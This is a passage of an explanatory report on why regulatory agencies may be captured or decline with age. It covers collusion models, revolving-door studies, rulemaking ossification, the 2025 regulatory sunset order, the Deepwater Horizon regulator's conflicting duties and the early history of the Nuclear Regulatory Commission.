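Suppose leniency is worth v = 10 to the firm, and the regulator loses c = 6 by granting it. If δ is 0.9, the firm can credibly promise a reward of up to 9, so a bargain is possible. If δ is 0.45, perhaps because the agency rotates its inspectors, the firm can credibly promise no more than 4.5. The bargain then fails, even though the firm would still gain more than the regulator would lose, because the regulator has no reason to believe that a reward of 6 or more will arrive. With these values of v and c, capture becomes possible once δ reaches 0.6.

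An agency's age matters only if it changes one of the three quantities in the condition. If δ is 0.9 on the day the agency opens, capture is possible in its first year. But age could change both δ and c. A firm has little to gain from cultivating officials whose agency may soon close, so δ should rise once an agency has survived its risky early years. The cost of leniency, c, should fall when newspapers and campaigners stop watching, as Bernstein said they do. A scandal would raise c again at any age.

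*The Life Cycle of Regulatory Agencies* (Martimort, 1999) models how repeated dealing between a regulator and a firm shapes an agency over its life. In the model, the legislature, the regulator and the firm all look ahead, and the legislature knows that the other two may collude. The gain from collusion is the extra profit the firm makes when the regulator hides what it knows about the firm's costs. The legislature can reduce that gain only by keeping the firm's output away from the efficient level. According to De Chiara and Schwarz's summary of the result in *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2023), this distortion grows over time.

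In this model, precautions against collusion can therefore make regulation steadily worse even if no official takes a favour. To an outsider, this would look much like the old age Bernstein described. The speed of the decline depends on how patient each party is and what each one knows, so two agencies of the same age could be in very different condition. This result is theoretical, and the eight real agencies Meier and Plumlee studied did not become more rigid.

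*Regulatory Inertia* (Faure-Grimaud and Martimort, 2003) argues that legal independence from politicians gives a regulator more room to collude with interest groups. Independence also makes it harder for the next government to change policy to suit itself, so politicians may accept the extra risk of capture in return for stability.

### Jobs as rewards

De Chiara and Schwarz asked why firms in rich countries reward officials with jobs rather than bribes. In their model, each official serves once and then leaves, but the firm remains and everyone can see whom it hires. An official deciding whether to be lenient can therefore check what happened to lenient predecessors. Only the two people involved see a bribe, so the firm can break its promise to one official without later officials finding out, and officials know this. Paying in advance doesn't help, because an official who already has the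 money has no reason to be lenient. De Chiara and Schwarz prove that in their model an unenforceable promise of a bribe cannot sustain capture, but a promise of a job can.

In each period the firm wants to launch a product that will earn it G. The product is dangerous with probability q. If it is dangerous, the official finds proof, and can sometimes hide it at a cost of c. With probability η the proof is impossible to hide. The most that the firm can credibly add to the official's later salary is

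δq(1 − η)G ÷ (1 − δqη)

If every product is dangerous and all proof can be hidden, then q = 1 and η = 0, and the formula becomes δG, the same limit as δv in the illustration above.

One of De Chiara and Schwarz's graphs uses G = 20, q = 0.5, η = 0.8 and c = 0.5, so there is something to hide and a way to hide it in only one period out of ten. Even so, at δ = 0.9 the firm can credibly promise a salary premium of about 2.8, more than five times the official's cost of hiding the proof. Capture becomes impossible only if δ falls below about 0.23. Rotating officials would not break this arrangement, because it does not depend on a lasting tie to any one of them.

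Banning all former officials from the industry would end the arrangement, but it would also waste what they know. De Chiara and Schwarz prefer a ban that applies only to officials who reported nothing against the firm. They admit this has a drawback where the firm's own conduct affects safety, because a firm that can hire an expert only after a bad report has a reason to invest too little in avoiding bad reports.

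A new agency has no former staff, so nobody can yet see how the industry treats them. A pattern of hiring former officials takes years to form and become widely known, which is perhaps the clearest way an agency's age could matter. Hiring also depends on the period. Mahoney's *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract* describes how American industries once gave political support in return for regulation that kept out competitors, under congressional committee chairs who held their posts for many years. After reforms in the 1970s weakened the chairs, jobs after government became a more important way for industries to share their gains with officials and legislators. An agency founded in 1934 would have gone through that change at about forty, and one founded in 1970 in its first decade.

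### Evidence on the revolving door

Researchers have found that the prospect of a job in industry can lead officials to go easy on a firm that might hire them, but it can also make them tougher, because a reputation for skill is what gets them hired.

*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) studies the US Patent and Trademark Office, where examiners decide whether an invention deserves a patent. Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door* describes an early version of the study, which covered more than 10,000 examiners and over a million applications between 2001 and 2015. About 1,000 of the examiners left to work on patent applications for private clients or companies. They had granted 10 to 16 per cent more patents to the firms that later hired them.

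That gap could arise because examiners join firms whose applications were good, so Tabakovic and Wollmann checked the quality of the patents by counting how often later patents cited them. In their summary for the Cato Institute, *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture*, patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations. Examiners were also generous to other firms near the one that eventually hired them, where they presumably might have applied. The effect was weaker in recessions, when firms were hiring fewer people. This is good evidence that the prospect of a job changed examiners' decisions, because their opinion of a firm's work should not depend on the job market.

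By contrast, trial lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator of financial markets, who left for private law firms had, if anything, been slightly tougher than those who did not, for example in collecting higher damages. The link was stronger for lawyers who joined firms that specialise in defending clients against the SEC. These findings come from *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014), which covers 336 lawyers and 284 civil cases over misleading accounts from 1990 to 2007. About a third of the lawyers left for private law firms, according to The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*.

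Lawyers who went on to work in Washington were an exception, as they tended to have been more lenient. Governance Intelligence's *Companies defended by former SEC lawyers may suffer greater penalties* also mentions some support for the idea that lawyers ease off in their last year before leaving. The data cover only cases that the SEC brought, so they would miss the most useful favour, a decision not to sue.

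The two results may differ because the employers wanted different things. A firm that files patents gains directly from a generous examiner. A law firm sells its knowledge of the SEC, and its clients will pay more for that knowledge if they fear the SEC. If so, the revolving door should do more harm when officials leave for the regulated firms than when they leave for those firms' advisers.

Evidence from elsewhere is just as divided. De Chiara and Schwarz cite Barbosa and Straub's study of Brazilian health purchasing, in which civil servants who later joined private suppliers had bought at lower prices than their colleagues. Hiring officials from suppliers was more harmful, since they bought more from their former employers and paid more. De Chiara and Schwarz also cite Kempf's work on Moody's, a private company that rates the safety of bonds. Moody's more accurate analysts were more likely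 to be hired by the banks that sell those bonds, but so were analysts who had been too optimistic about particular deals. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, call the research on whether departing staff have weakened the SEC inconclusive. The patent office and the SEC were many decades old when these studies began, so neither study can show whether leniency grew as the agency aged.

### Borrowed information and a shared outlook

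Officials can favour an industry without expecting anything in return, because the industry knows more than they do. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a regulator that must find out a firm's costs and report them to the government. The regulator can pay for an independent study or use a less accurate one that the firm provides for free. Submitting the firm's study saves money, and the government cannot tell the difference.

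Suppose half of all firms have low costs, and a study of a firm's costs is right nine times in ten if the regulator does it but only six times in ten if the firm does. A finding that costs are low is then 90 per cent likely to be correct if it comes from the regulator's study and 60 per cent likely if it comes from the firm's. The firm gains when the regulator relies on the less accurate study, because a low-cost firm can more easily pass for a high-cost one and collect a higher payment. No promise is involved, so δ plays no part, and soft capture could occur even between parties who will never meet again.

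Agrell and Gautier give three examples. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration relied on standards that trade and professional associations wrote. For its 1974 limit on vinyl chloride, a cancer-causing gas used to make plastics, it relied on industry consultants' estimate that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. In Europe, the association of electricity network operators began work in July 2009 and in practice took over drafting common technical rules for the grid. The EU agency formally responsible for those rules was not due to start until March 2011. In Sweden, the government told the energy regulator to write rules on the quality of electricity supply, but in 2001 the regulator instead endorsed a voluntary scheme from the distributors' trade association. When parliament pressed it again for its own rules, its 2005 proposal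 borrowed the scheme's structure and compensation amounts.

All three cases involved young regulators, and the European agency had not yet opened, so agencies seem to depend on industry for information from the start. This dependence can get worse if the industry grows and the agency does not. Between 1971 and 2004, the number of workers under the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's protection rose from 58 million to 115 million while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100, so the number of workers per employee rose from about 25,000 to about 55,000. But that was a budget decision and would have hurt an agency of any age. Industry's figures also do not always determine the outcome. The agency issued its vinyl chloride limit despite the inflated estimate.

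Cultural capture is a subtler kind of dependence, in which officials come to see the world as the industry does. An article in ProMarket, an online magazine of the University of Chicago, applies the idea to the SEC's enforcement lawyers. They deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies, and many later become defense lawyers themselves, so they often hear that private shareholder lawsuits are worthless. They almost never meet the lawyers who bring those lawsuits, even when both are pursuing the same company. The article suggests that SEC lawyers might therefore use their discretion in ways that undercut private claims. This hypothesis is hard to test because an official who agrees with the industry more after ten years may have absorbed its prejudices or may have learned that it was right about some things.

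This explanation is the most obviously related to time, but it concerns how long officials have spent around the industry rather than the agency's age. A sixty-year-old agency with high turnover could have a fresher outlook than a five-year-old one that recruited most of its staff from the industry. The worry is greatest for officials who spend years on a firm's premises, such as resident bank examiners.

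### Avoiding complaints

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, offers a rival account in which officials want to do a good job and have no wish to help the industry, but also care about their professional reputation. They know that some of them are better judges than others. The regulated firm knows its own costs, so it can recognise a mistake. It complains loudly when a decision is too tough and keeps quiet when one is too generous. Able officials don't mind the publicity, because it shows how good their decisions are, but less able ones are sometimes generous merely to avoid exposure. The firm therefore gets too many favourable decisions without paying for them.

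The two accounts differ over how long officials should serve. In the capture account, long terms are dangerous because trust builds up over a long relationship and each side can use past favours to blackmail the other, an argument Leaver cites from the economist Jean Tirole. In Leaver's account, long terms are helpful because an official with years left in the job cares more about getting decisions right and less about what the next employer will think.

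Leaver tested her theory on the American state commissions that set electricity prices. A utility will ask for a price review when its costs rise, but when they fall, the commission has to start the review against the utility's wishes. Capture theory predicts that commissions whose members serve long terms will start fewer reviews when costs fall, while hers predicts more. Her data covered 99 utilities in 39 states from 1982 to 1990.

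Going from five-year to six-year terms raised the chance of a review in a given year by about twelve percentage points for the utilities whose costs were falling most, and did not change it for those whose costs were rising most. Each additional year also lowered household prices by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour, which probably saved the average household about $7 a year. Leaver puts the saving at about $20, but her figure assumes that an average household used over 30,000 kilowatt-hours a year, and American households of the time used closer to 10,000.

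Five of the states changed their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them, and their average term fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of utilities facing a new review fell from 64 to 5 per cent in those states, compared with a fall from 57 to about 25 per cent in the 24 states that kept terms of six years or more. The difference between the two falls is 26 percentage points, with a standard error of 15, so it is only weak support by itself. The yearbooks Leaver used also do not consistently record who asked for each review, and some of her reviews must be requests from utilities for higher prices. The lower bills are reassuring on that point, since successful requests would have raised them.

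Leaver's result is strong evidence against the view that officials become friendlier to firms the longer they stay, but weaker evidence against capture in general. She says laws had by then largely stopped commissioners from moving into industry jobs. Her test therefore could not detect the bargain that De Chiara and Schwarz describe. Her result also concerns how long commissioners serve rather than how old the agency is, and a century-old commission may have members on four-year terms. If Leaver is right, an agency becomes timid when only firms complain about its mistakes. That could happen as public interest fades, but it could equally happen in an agency's first year.

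### How much proof a claim of capture needs

Most accusations of capture come with far less evidence than Leaver's. Carpenter and Moss, who reviewed the field after the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009 had prompted many such claims, complain that critics rarely test them. They define capture as an industry deliberately and consistently directing regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, and show that policy moved away from it. The critic should also show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change and that its efforts plausibly caused a good part of it.

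Firms can profit from a rule without having captured the regulator. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation redistributes income, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some. For the same reason, they reject Stigler's advice to infer a law's purpose from its effects. They accept that their standard for identifying capture may miss some real cases, but think critics currently find capture far too often. Observers can also mistake an agency's weakness for capture. Shapiro's *Old and New Capture* describes agencies whose officials want to protect the public but lack the money and procedural freedom to do it.

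By this standard, even the patent study doesn't fully establish capture. It shows that examiners favour firms that might hire them, but not that the firms intended to reward leniency. Cultural capture would often fail the test of intent, because it can happen without anyone planning it. But Leaver's cautious officials might count as captured, because the utility in her model times its complaints deliberately. If capture means only a lasting tilt towards the industry, all of these cases count.

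Carpenter and Moss also want critics to say how severe the capture is. They call capture strong if the public would be better off with no regulation or an entirely new agency, and weak if industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but still leaves the public better off than it would be without regulation. They suspect that weak capture is common and strong capture much rarer. If so, closing the agency would usually be the wrong remedy.

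The history of the ICC looks less certain under this test. In the 1892 letter with the "barrier" remark, Olney also predicted that the commission would take the railways' view more readily as it aged. Carpenter and Moss point out that this was a forecast by one lawyer with a stake in the matter, not evidence of what the commissioners later did. Huntington's figures on freight rates are better evidence of a tilt toward the railways, and the railways' lobbying on the ICC's behalf is evidence of intent. Showing that the lobbying caused the tilt is harder, because Congress had ordered a fair return for the railways.

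Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board comes closest to a proven American case of capture, since witnesses at the 1975 Senate hearings argued openly that it served the airlines and failed the public. But they say nobody has conclusively shown that the airlines' own actions made the board favor them. The board also shut out new airlines from the start, so the best-documented case of capture in American regulation doesn't show an agency being captured as it aged.

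## Why do rules go stale and missions shift?

A regulator that no industry has captured can still fail the public if its rules become outdated or its staff drift into doing a different job. Age may contribute to both problems, but American lawyers who study outdated rules mostly blame the rulemaking process, which Congress, presidents and judges have made longer for old and new agencies alike.

### From proposal to lawsuit

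The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 set out a short procedure for making rules. According to GAO (1998), the audit office of the US Congress, an agency publishes a proposal, takes public comments, usually for at least 30 days, and then publishes the final rule with a general statement of its purpose. Officials once did this with very little effort. In 1959 the National Park Service dealt with the public's views on a rule for two Utah parks in one sentence, saying it had considered all relevant matters. Yackee and Yackee (2012), in *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, quote that sentence as typical of its time.

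Most of the delay now comes before an agency proposes a rule. Courts reject a final rule if the proposal did not foreshadow it or identify the studies behind it, so officials have to nearly finish a rule before they announce it. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) cites a study of ninety rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which spent an average of four years on each rule before proposing it and a year and a half afterwards.

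The comment period is short, but the agency must answer every comment that raises a material point. McGarity (2013), in *Testimony of Thomas O. McGarity*, told a Senate subcommittee that wealthy firms hire consultants and lawyers to attack every detail of a proposal. The agency can't ignore any of these attacks, because a court might send the whole rule back over one unanswered point. In 1986 the Park Service needed nearly 6,000 words to answer comments on a rule about signs and structures in one Washington park, and about as many to explain the rule.

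Since 1981, executive agencies have also had to send their rules to the president's budget office for review, with an analysis of costs and benefits for the major ones. One such analysis can cost more than $2 million. Congress has added requirements to analyze the effects on small businesses, paperwork, and state governments. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS, 1993), which advises the government on procedure, urged presidents to reserve review for the most important rules and to keep extra analysis to a minimum.

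Then a firm that dislikes the final rule can sue. The 1946 act lets judges strike down rules that are arbitrary or unlawful. From the early 1970s the federal appeals court in Washington read this as requiring agencies to give detailed reasons, an approach lawyers call hard look review, and in 1983 the Supreme Court endorsed a version of it. How often rules fail in the Washington court is disputed. Pierce has put the share at half or more, and Patricia Wald, a judge on that court, at 22 per cent. Agencies often recover from these losses. The law professor William Jordan followed 61 cases in which the court sent a rule back between 1985 and 1995, and found only five in which the agency could not rescue its policy.

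### Why agencies might stop writing rules

McGarity (1992), in *Some Thoughts on "Deossifying" the Rulemaking Process*, argued that these layers had made the procedure so burdensome that agencies were looking for ways around it. He expected them to leave some problems unregulated, take longer to write other rules, abandon proposals halfway, and make policy by less open means such as guidance documents or decisions in individual cases.

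His argument also explains why existing rules go stale. Officials who have spent years getting a rule through have a strong reason to leave it alone, because revising it means starting again. The EPA must by law review its national air quality standards every five years, but McGarity says it has rarely finished a review on time without a lawsuit to force it.

Other agencies stopped relying on rules. The federal road safety agency lost six of twelve court cases over its rules but only one over its orders to recall defective cars. It moved from writing safety standards to ordering recalls, which can only happen after defective cars are already on the road.

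McGarity's main example is the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In its first years it issued limits on asbestos, vinyl chloride, benzene, cotton dust and many other hazards. It issued fewer in the 1980s and 1990s, and from 2001 it issued no significant health standard until it proposed a limit on silica dust in 2013. OSHA estimated that this limit would save nearly 700 lives a year. It issued the final rule in 2016.

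Bernstein predicted this pattern of energetic youth and sluggish middle age, but McGarity doesn't attribute it to age itself. A regulator that opened in 1995 would have met the same obstacles in its first year. Age matters only indirectly, because an older agency has more rules to revise and each revision takes as much work as a new rule.

### Testing the thesis

Yackee and Yackee tested the thesis on the Department of the Interior, which regulates grazing, mining, national parks and endangered species. Its four main rule-writing bureaus existed throughout 1950–1990, so the Yackees could compare the years before and after the procedural build-up, using 1975 as the dividing line. They matched 2,792 proposals with 2,718 final rules by hand.

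The department issued over 50 per cent more proposals and final rules a year in the later period. The Yackees also found no switch to press releases, internal orders or rules issued without public comment. The table shows what changed.

| Department of the Interior | 1950–75 | 1976–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Rules finished within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
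| Rules finished within a year | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a Park Service proposal | 1,161 words | 3,206 words |
| Average length of a Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The Yackees concluded that the evidence for ossification was mixed and fairly weak. They applied McGarity's standard. He had contrasted rules that took one or two years in the 1960s with later ones that took five, and only 17 of the Yackees' rules took that long. They also thought that some of the extra time led to better explanations. Still, the share of rules finished within 200 days halved, which is a big change. Pierce, replying in the same issue, called the difference relatively small and so understated the best evidence for his own side.

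The growth in volume is weaker evidence against McGarity than it looks, because much of it came from a single law. The Fish and Wildlife Service's output of rules rose by over 170 per cent, but by the late 1980s most of them concerned the Endangered Species Act of 1973, and its other rules held steady at about sixteen a year. Output fell at the Bureau of Indian Affairs and the Park Service, whose budgets had shrunk. The Yackees also counted how often the Congressional Record mentioned each bureau, and found that rule-making tended to follow Congress's attention. Money and political demand seem to explain the number of rules better than procedure does.

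O'Connell (2007), in *Political Cycles of Rulemaking*, studied rulemaking across the federal government from 1983 to 2003, using agencies' twice-yearly reports on their regulatory plans. Agencies still made many rules through notice and comment, so she doubted that the process had significantly ossified. But a wide range of agencies issued a growing number of rules without prior comment, which suggests that they find the full procedure burdensome enough to avoid. Raso (2015), in *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, found that agencies avoid it most when a lawsuit is unlikely, skipping it for more than 90 per cent of rules in those situations.

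O'Connell's data begin after the build-up, so they can't show whether agencies were quicker before it. The same is true of an earlier study by the Yackees, which covered rules across the government from 1983 to 2006. It compared rules that needed White House review or a small-business analysis with rules that did not, and found that these steps did not significantly lengthen the time needed to complete a rule.

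All these tests can miss the most important delay. The Yackees measure time from a rule's proposal, but in the EPA study nearly three-quarters of the rulemaking time had passed by then. Their averages also mix trivial rules with important ones. Pierce says ossification affects only the hundred or so rules a year with large economic stakes, and McGarity conceded in 2013 that the process works reasonably well for ordinary rules. Pierce also admits that nobody has studied a large sample of the high-stakes rules, so the narrower thesis is untested.

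Counts of proposed rules miss those that officials never attempted because they expected to lose, as the Yackees acknowledge. OSHA's inactivity after 2001 may be an example, but it is hard to know how much of it was due to procedure and how much to politics, since the Bush administration did not favor new workplace rules. It is also hard to separate the effects of procedure from those of opposition. The rules that move slowly are the ones that companies fight, and a company with enough money would presumably find a way to delay a rule under a simpler procedure too.

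### Rules that expire too easily

Kovacs (2018) argues that slow rule-making has left agencies unable to respond to elections, and that presidents have stepped in to make key decisions themselves. President Trump did this on 9 April 2025 with an executive order that made ten agencies and subagencies put a one-year expiry date on their existing energy regulations, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Pushes the Reset Button on America's Energy Regulations* (2025). Each rule would lapse unless the agency invited comments on the rule's costs and benefits and then chose to extend it. The White House promised that rules not extended would be gone by 30 September 2026. Jones Day's *Trump Administration's Regulatory Sunset Executive Order Finds Similarities in Longstanding Texas Act* (2025) likens the order to a Texas law that puts expiry dates on whole agencies.

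Expiry dates remove outdated rules that nobody has time to revise, but they also remove useful rules that nobody has time to renew. The ordinary procedure also guards against careless repeal. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled against officials who had withdrawn a car safety rule without justifying it. An agency that lets a rule expire may never have to give its reasons.

The order has had much less effect than the White House announced. In May 2026, the Department of Energy tried to put expiry dates on 21 sets of regulations using a shortcut called a direct final rule, which takes effect as published unless someone submits a significant objection. One commenter objected that the regulations would lapse even if the department never held the comment periods it had promised. Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) reports that the department withdrew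 the rule on 9 July. An identical proposal was still pending, with no date for a decision.

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity and gas, got further. RTO Insider reported that it picked 53 regulations to expire. Its rule took effect on 5 December 2025, except for one provision that it dropped after an objection. The order set a one-year limit, so the regulations were due to lapse on 5 December 2026 unless the commission extended them.

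The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) read the order narrowly. The order exempts permitting systems that Congress has authorised, and the commission concluded in *The Sunset Rule* (2025) that the vast majority of its regulations fell outside the order for that or similar reasons. Most of the rules it chose were already unused or redundant. One set of hearing procedures had never been used, another had not been used since the 1970s, and several record-keeping rules duplicated each other. These rules will lapse on 8 January 2027 unless the commission extends them.

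One of its choices was a live safety rule requiring designers of new reactors to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant. The commission argued that newer rules covered the same ground and that the cost was no longer worth the gain in safety. After critical comments, it withheld the change in a January 2026 Federal Register notice, but went ahead three months later. According to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026), the requirement will expire on 8 April 2027 unless the commission extends it, by up to five years. The outcome will show whether an expiry date can remove a contested protection as easily as an unused form.

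### Two duties in one agency

An agency's mission can shift even when its rules don't change. One cause is a mandate with two conflicting duties, which lets the more rewarding duty gradually take over. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, long had to both promote flying and make it safe. The conflict was starker at the Minerals Management Service, which collected revenue from offshore drilling and also regulated its safety.

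Interior Secretary James Watt created the Minerals Management Service in 1982, after an inquiry found that the government was collecting too little of the royalties oil companies owed it. The agency leased the seabed to the companies, collected the money, and inspected their rigs. On 20 April 2010 a blowout destroyed the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven workers died, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days.

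President Obama appointed a national commission to investigate, and its report, *Deep Water* (2011), concluded that raising revenue had become the agency's dominant objective. Industry and government both profited from drilling farther offshore, but nobody strengthened oversight to match the greater risk. The commission also found that the agency's leaders lacked technical expertise and that its inspectors had too little training and funding. A separate Interior Department review in September 2010 counted 55 inspectors for about 3,000 installations in the Gulf.

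Some officials had also become too friendly with the industry. The department's inspector general reported in 2008 that staff in the Colorado office that sold the government's share of the oil had taken gifts from oil companies. In 2010 the inspector general's office reported that an inspector in Louisiana had examined a company's platforms while negotiating for a job with that company.

The double mandate probably did its harm at the top of the agency, since different people collected royalties and inspected rigs. Directors answered to politicians who asked about revenue every year but hardly ever about blowouts. The mandate was not the only cause. The commission said that the industry, members of Congress and several administrations had resisted or failed to support stronger rules and larger budgets, and a pure safety agency would have faced that resistance too. Age does not explain the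 conflict, which existed from the agency's first day. Four weeks after the blowout, the Interior Secretary ordered the service split into separate bodies for leasing, safety and revenue.

### New political masters

Elections can also change an agency's work by changing who gives the orders. In 1992, for example, the Department of Transportation proposed to relax the limits on how long lorry drivers could stay on the road between rests, and the Clinton administration scrapped the idea two weeks after taking office. O'Connell found that agencies generally hurried to finish rules in the last three months of a presidency. Some agencies withdrew more unfinished proposals after control of Congress changed than after a new president took office. OSHA finished a set of standards on workplace strain injuries in the last months of Clinton's presidency, but Congress cancelled them in 2001 with President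 Bush's approval.

Legal independence gives only partial protection. The NRC is an independent commission, yet it wrote that it "lacks any discretion" over whether to issue its rule on expiry dates. It still had discretion over which regulations to include, and used it.

This kind of drift can happen to an agency at any age (the US government's AI institute has already changed its name), and it can reverse at the next election. It isn't always bad, since voters may want an agency to do something different, and an agency that ignored every election would also be a problem. Drift becomes a safety problem when the new priorities remove a protection the law still requires, or when staff learn to avoid any project that might outlast the current president.

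### A world that moves on

Even with a constant mandate and steady political support, an agency can end up overseeing something it no longer understands. This also happened to the Minerals Management Service. Most of its rules were written when the industry drilled in shallow water from fixed platforms. By about 2000, companies in the Gulf produced more oil from deep water than from shallow, using floating rigs and wells under much higher pressure. The agency's budget had reached its lowest point in 1996, while this expansion was under way.

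In 2010, no federal rule required the pressure test that BP's crew misread on the day of the blowout, or specified how to do it. The test checks whether the cement at the bottom of a well is holding back the oil and gas, and misreading it was one of the direct causes of the disaster.

The agency had seen part of the problem. In 1991 it raised the idea of requiring each operator to run a formal safety management system. The industry asked to do this voluntarily, and the agency agreed. In 2009 it proposed a partial requirement, and the operators objected. It issued the full rule in October 2010, six months after the blowout. The rule took a little over a year on the Yackees' measure, which runs from proposal to publication, but nineteen years from when the agency first raised the idea. One case can't show how common such delays are, but it shows that a rule can look quick in the data and still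 come too late.

### Forgetting after quiet years

Before 2010, the largest blowout in American waters was off Santa Barbara in 1969, 41 years earlier. In *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), the British psychologist James Reason explained why long gaps between disasters are dangerous. Every hazardous organisation has to divide its effort between production and protection. Managers can measure production every week, but a year without an accident looks the same whether the defences were strong or the organisation was lucky. So managers gradually give up safety margin to increase production. An accident prompts a burst of safety improvements, after which the margin starts to shrink again.

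As in Carpenter and Lewis's model of agency closures, a clean record is weak evidence of safety when failures are rare. Suppose cutting inspections raised the rate of disasters from one every hundred years to one every twenty. The agency would still have a 61 per cent chance of a decade without a disaster, compared with 90 per cent under full inspections. Anyone who wanted further cuts could then cite a disaster-free decade as proof that the first cut was harmless.

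The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a subtler process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The booster rockets of NASA's space shuttle had rubber seals meant to stop hot gas from reaching the joints. After the second flight, in 1981, engineers found seal damage that the design did not allow for. They studied it, decided there was enough safety margin, and flew again. Each safe return made the next case of damage look more normal, until the seals failed on a cold morning in January 1986 and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In her account, the engineers broke no rules and accepted the damage through careful official reviews.

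The evidence for both ideas comes mainly from operators, the organisations that run the plant or fly the machine, and there is less support for applying them to regulators. Most of the evidence is also case studies of disasters, which leave out organisations that stayed careful through long quiet periods.

The closest evidence concerns NASA's safety staff, who were supposed to check the engineers. The presidential commission on the Challenger accident found that NASA had reduced these staff after declaring the shuttle operational, following only four test flights. Some of those who remained worked under the managers they were meant to check. In a 1990 article, Vaughan argued that NASA's overseers depended on NASA for information and, in the case of the internal units, for their resources. This is good evidence that success can weaken oversight, although the safety staff were part of NASA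 rather than an independent regulator.

Interior's rule-making record supports half of the idea, that an accident can make an agency more active, at least when it brings a new law. In November 1968 an explosion at a coal mine in Farmington, West Virginia, killed 78 miners, and Congress passed a new mine safety law the following year. The department's Bureau of Mines had typically proposed three or four rules a year. It proposed eleven in 1970, twenty-one in 1971 and twelve in 1972. We can't tell whether the bureau would have slowed down again, because the department moved mine safety to a new agency in 1973. The decline in rule-making at the Bureau of Indian Affairs in the 1980s is a better example of fading, since Congress had stopped paying attention to the bureau, though the Yackees call their explanation speculative. A proper test would track inspections and penalties at many agencies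 and compare them with the time since the last disaster, and neither Reason nor Vaughan ran one.

Regulators also have an advantage over the operators Reason describes, because they oversee many firms and can learn from near misses even when a single firm has had none. The commission on the BP spill counted 79 accidents in the Gulf between 1996 and 2009 in which crews lost control of a well, and found that workers in American waters had been dying at more than four times the rate of those in European waters. The Minerals Management Service had tried to make companies report more of these warning signs, but operators called the reporting too burdensome, and in 2003 the White House opposed it too.

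## What happened to nuclear regulators as they aged?

The first American nuclear regulator had the same conflict of duties as the Minerals Management Service, and Congress ended the conflict in the same way, by splitting the agency. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both to encourage companies to build nuclear power plants and to regulate the plants' safety. According to the NRC's *History*, the AEC's regulators tried to protect the public without holding back the industry with overly strict rules.

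The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and its commissioners could see the problem. They appointed a separate director of regulation in 1961, moved the regulators to a separate site in 1963, and asked Congress for a full legal separation in 1973. By then they had lost much of their standing with Congress and the public. In 1965 they had decided not to publish a study of the potential harm from a severe reactor accident, and in 1971 a federal court ruled that they were neglecting environmental law. President Ford signed the law that split the agency on 11 October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) opened on 19 January 1975, according to government historians Wellock and Boyle (2025). Nuclear power development went to another agency, which became part of the Department of Energy in 1977.

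The NRC was legally a new agency, but it took over the AEC's regulatory staff and responsibility for 53 operating plants. Within weeks, in March 1975, a worker using a candle to look for air leaks at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama set fire to electrical cables, and the fire disabled much of a reactor's safety equipment. According to *Regulating the NRC* (Schaefer 2002), the fire brought the agency into disrepute in its first year.

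### Three Mile Island and the resident inspectors

The NRC was only four years old when it was slow to act on a warning about the kind of failure that caused the Three Mile Island accident. On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Pennsylvania plant and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. About half the reactor core melted, although very little radiation escaped. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, where the operators made the same mistake but caught it in time. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, spent more than a year trying to interest his superiors in that incident, and reached two of the commissioners only six days before the accident.

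A presidential commission led by John Kemeny concluded that the NRC had concentrated on licensing new plants and paid too little attention to how utilities ran the existing ones. The NRC then held back new operating licences for about a year while it wrote requirements for operator training, control rooms and emergency planning.

The accident also sped up an effort, already under way, to station inspectors permanently at plants. Until the late 1970s inspectors travelled from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time on site, much of it reading records. The government tried stationing inspectors at plants from 1974 to 1976, and the NRC sent out the first 20 permanent resident inspectors in 1978. By 1981 it had residents at every operating site, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. About 150 residents now work at the plants,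 with at least two at each. They visit control rooms, watch tests and repairs, and hear safety complaints from workers.

Resident inspectors see the same managers every day, so Congress worried that they would lose their objectivity. The NRC first limited each posting to three years and raised the limit to five in 1981. By 1983 it had still not enforced the rule, because it feared that inspectors would resign. GAO's *NRC Needs Alternative To Mandatory Relocation* reported that moving cost an inspector about $7,700 out of pocket, and that residents said they needed one to two years to learn a plant. When the NRC began transferring regional inspectors to plant sites, the share of reactor inspectors it lost each year rose from 3.5 to 17 per cent.

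Against those costs, the auditors found little sign that resident inspectors had lost their objectivity. In one lapse they described, a regional inspector took free tickets from a utility employee. Canada had kept two resident inspectors at each plant for about twenty years without making them move, and reported no suspected cases of lost objectivity, although a regulator that had grown too friendly might not notice them.

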